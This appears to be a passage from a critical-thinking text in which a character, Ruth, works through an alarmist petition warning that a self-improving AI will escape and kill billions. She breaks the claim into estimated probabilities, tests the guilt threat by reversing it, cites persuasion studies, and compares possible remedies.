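"Within two years, a company will build an AI that can improve itself. It will escape, and billions of people will die. Sign our petition to close every data centre. If you read this and don't sign, you will share the blame."

Ruth restates the claim without the threat by removing the last sentence, which contains no evidence about AI. This leaves a prediction and a proposed remedy, which she can examine separately.

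Ruth isn't sure about any of the steps, so she gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for each one, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a self-improving AI within two years. | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| It escapes. | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Billions of people die. | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| **Whole story** | **0.01%** | **0.6%** | **12%** |

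The range is very wide, but even the low estimate is 1,000 times Price's limit, so Ruth shouldn't ignore the danger. She also shouldn't accept the message's claim that it will definitely happen.

Ruth can test the threat by imagining its reverse: "AI could cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. If you sign that petition, you will share the blame for their deaths." One side blames her for not signing and the other for signing, so the blame doesn't help her decide which is right. If one message seems stirring and the other manipulative, that may be because she already favours one side. She still has to compare the evidence for the two predictions.

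There is some experimental support for this step. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies with conflicting results. Telling participants to be fair didn't stop them from favouring the study that suited them. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. But looking for too many alternatives can backfire. In a hindsight experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently found this difficult and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. So Ruth should probably look for only two or three good objections.

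Ruth can ask which action follows from the warning. Closing every data centre would also shut down hospital records and banking systems, and the message gives no reason to think a petition could achieve it. A law requiring safety tests might reduce the same danger with much less disruption. Ruth could therefore refuse to sign the petition and write to her representative about the tests instead. Someone who believed the high estimate could reasonably support more drastic measures, but would still need evidence that they would work.

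Campaigners could make their message easier to assess by answering the best objections to it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of more than 100 comparisons found that messages that answered objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, at least outside advertising. Nobody knows whether the objections raised at the Harvard talk made Nate Soares more convincing. Honest campaigners will sometimes have to mention an objection they can't answer, even if it makes their message less persuasive.
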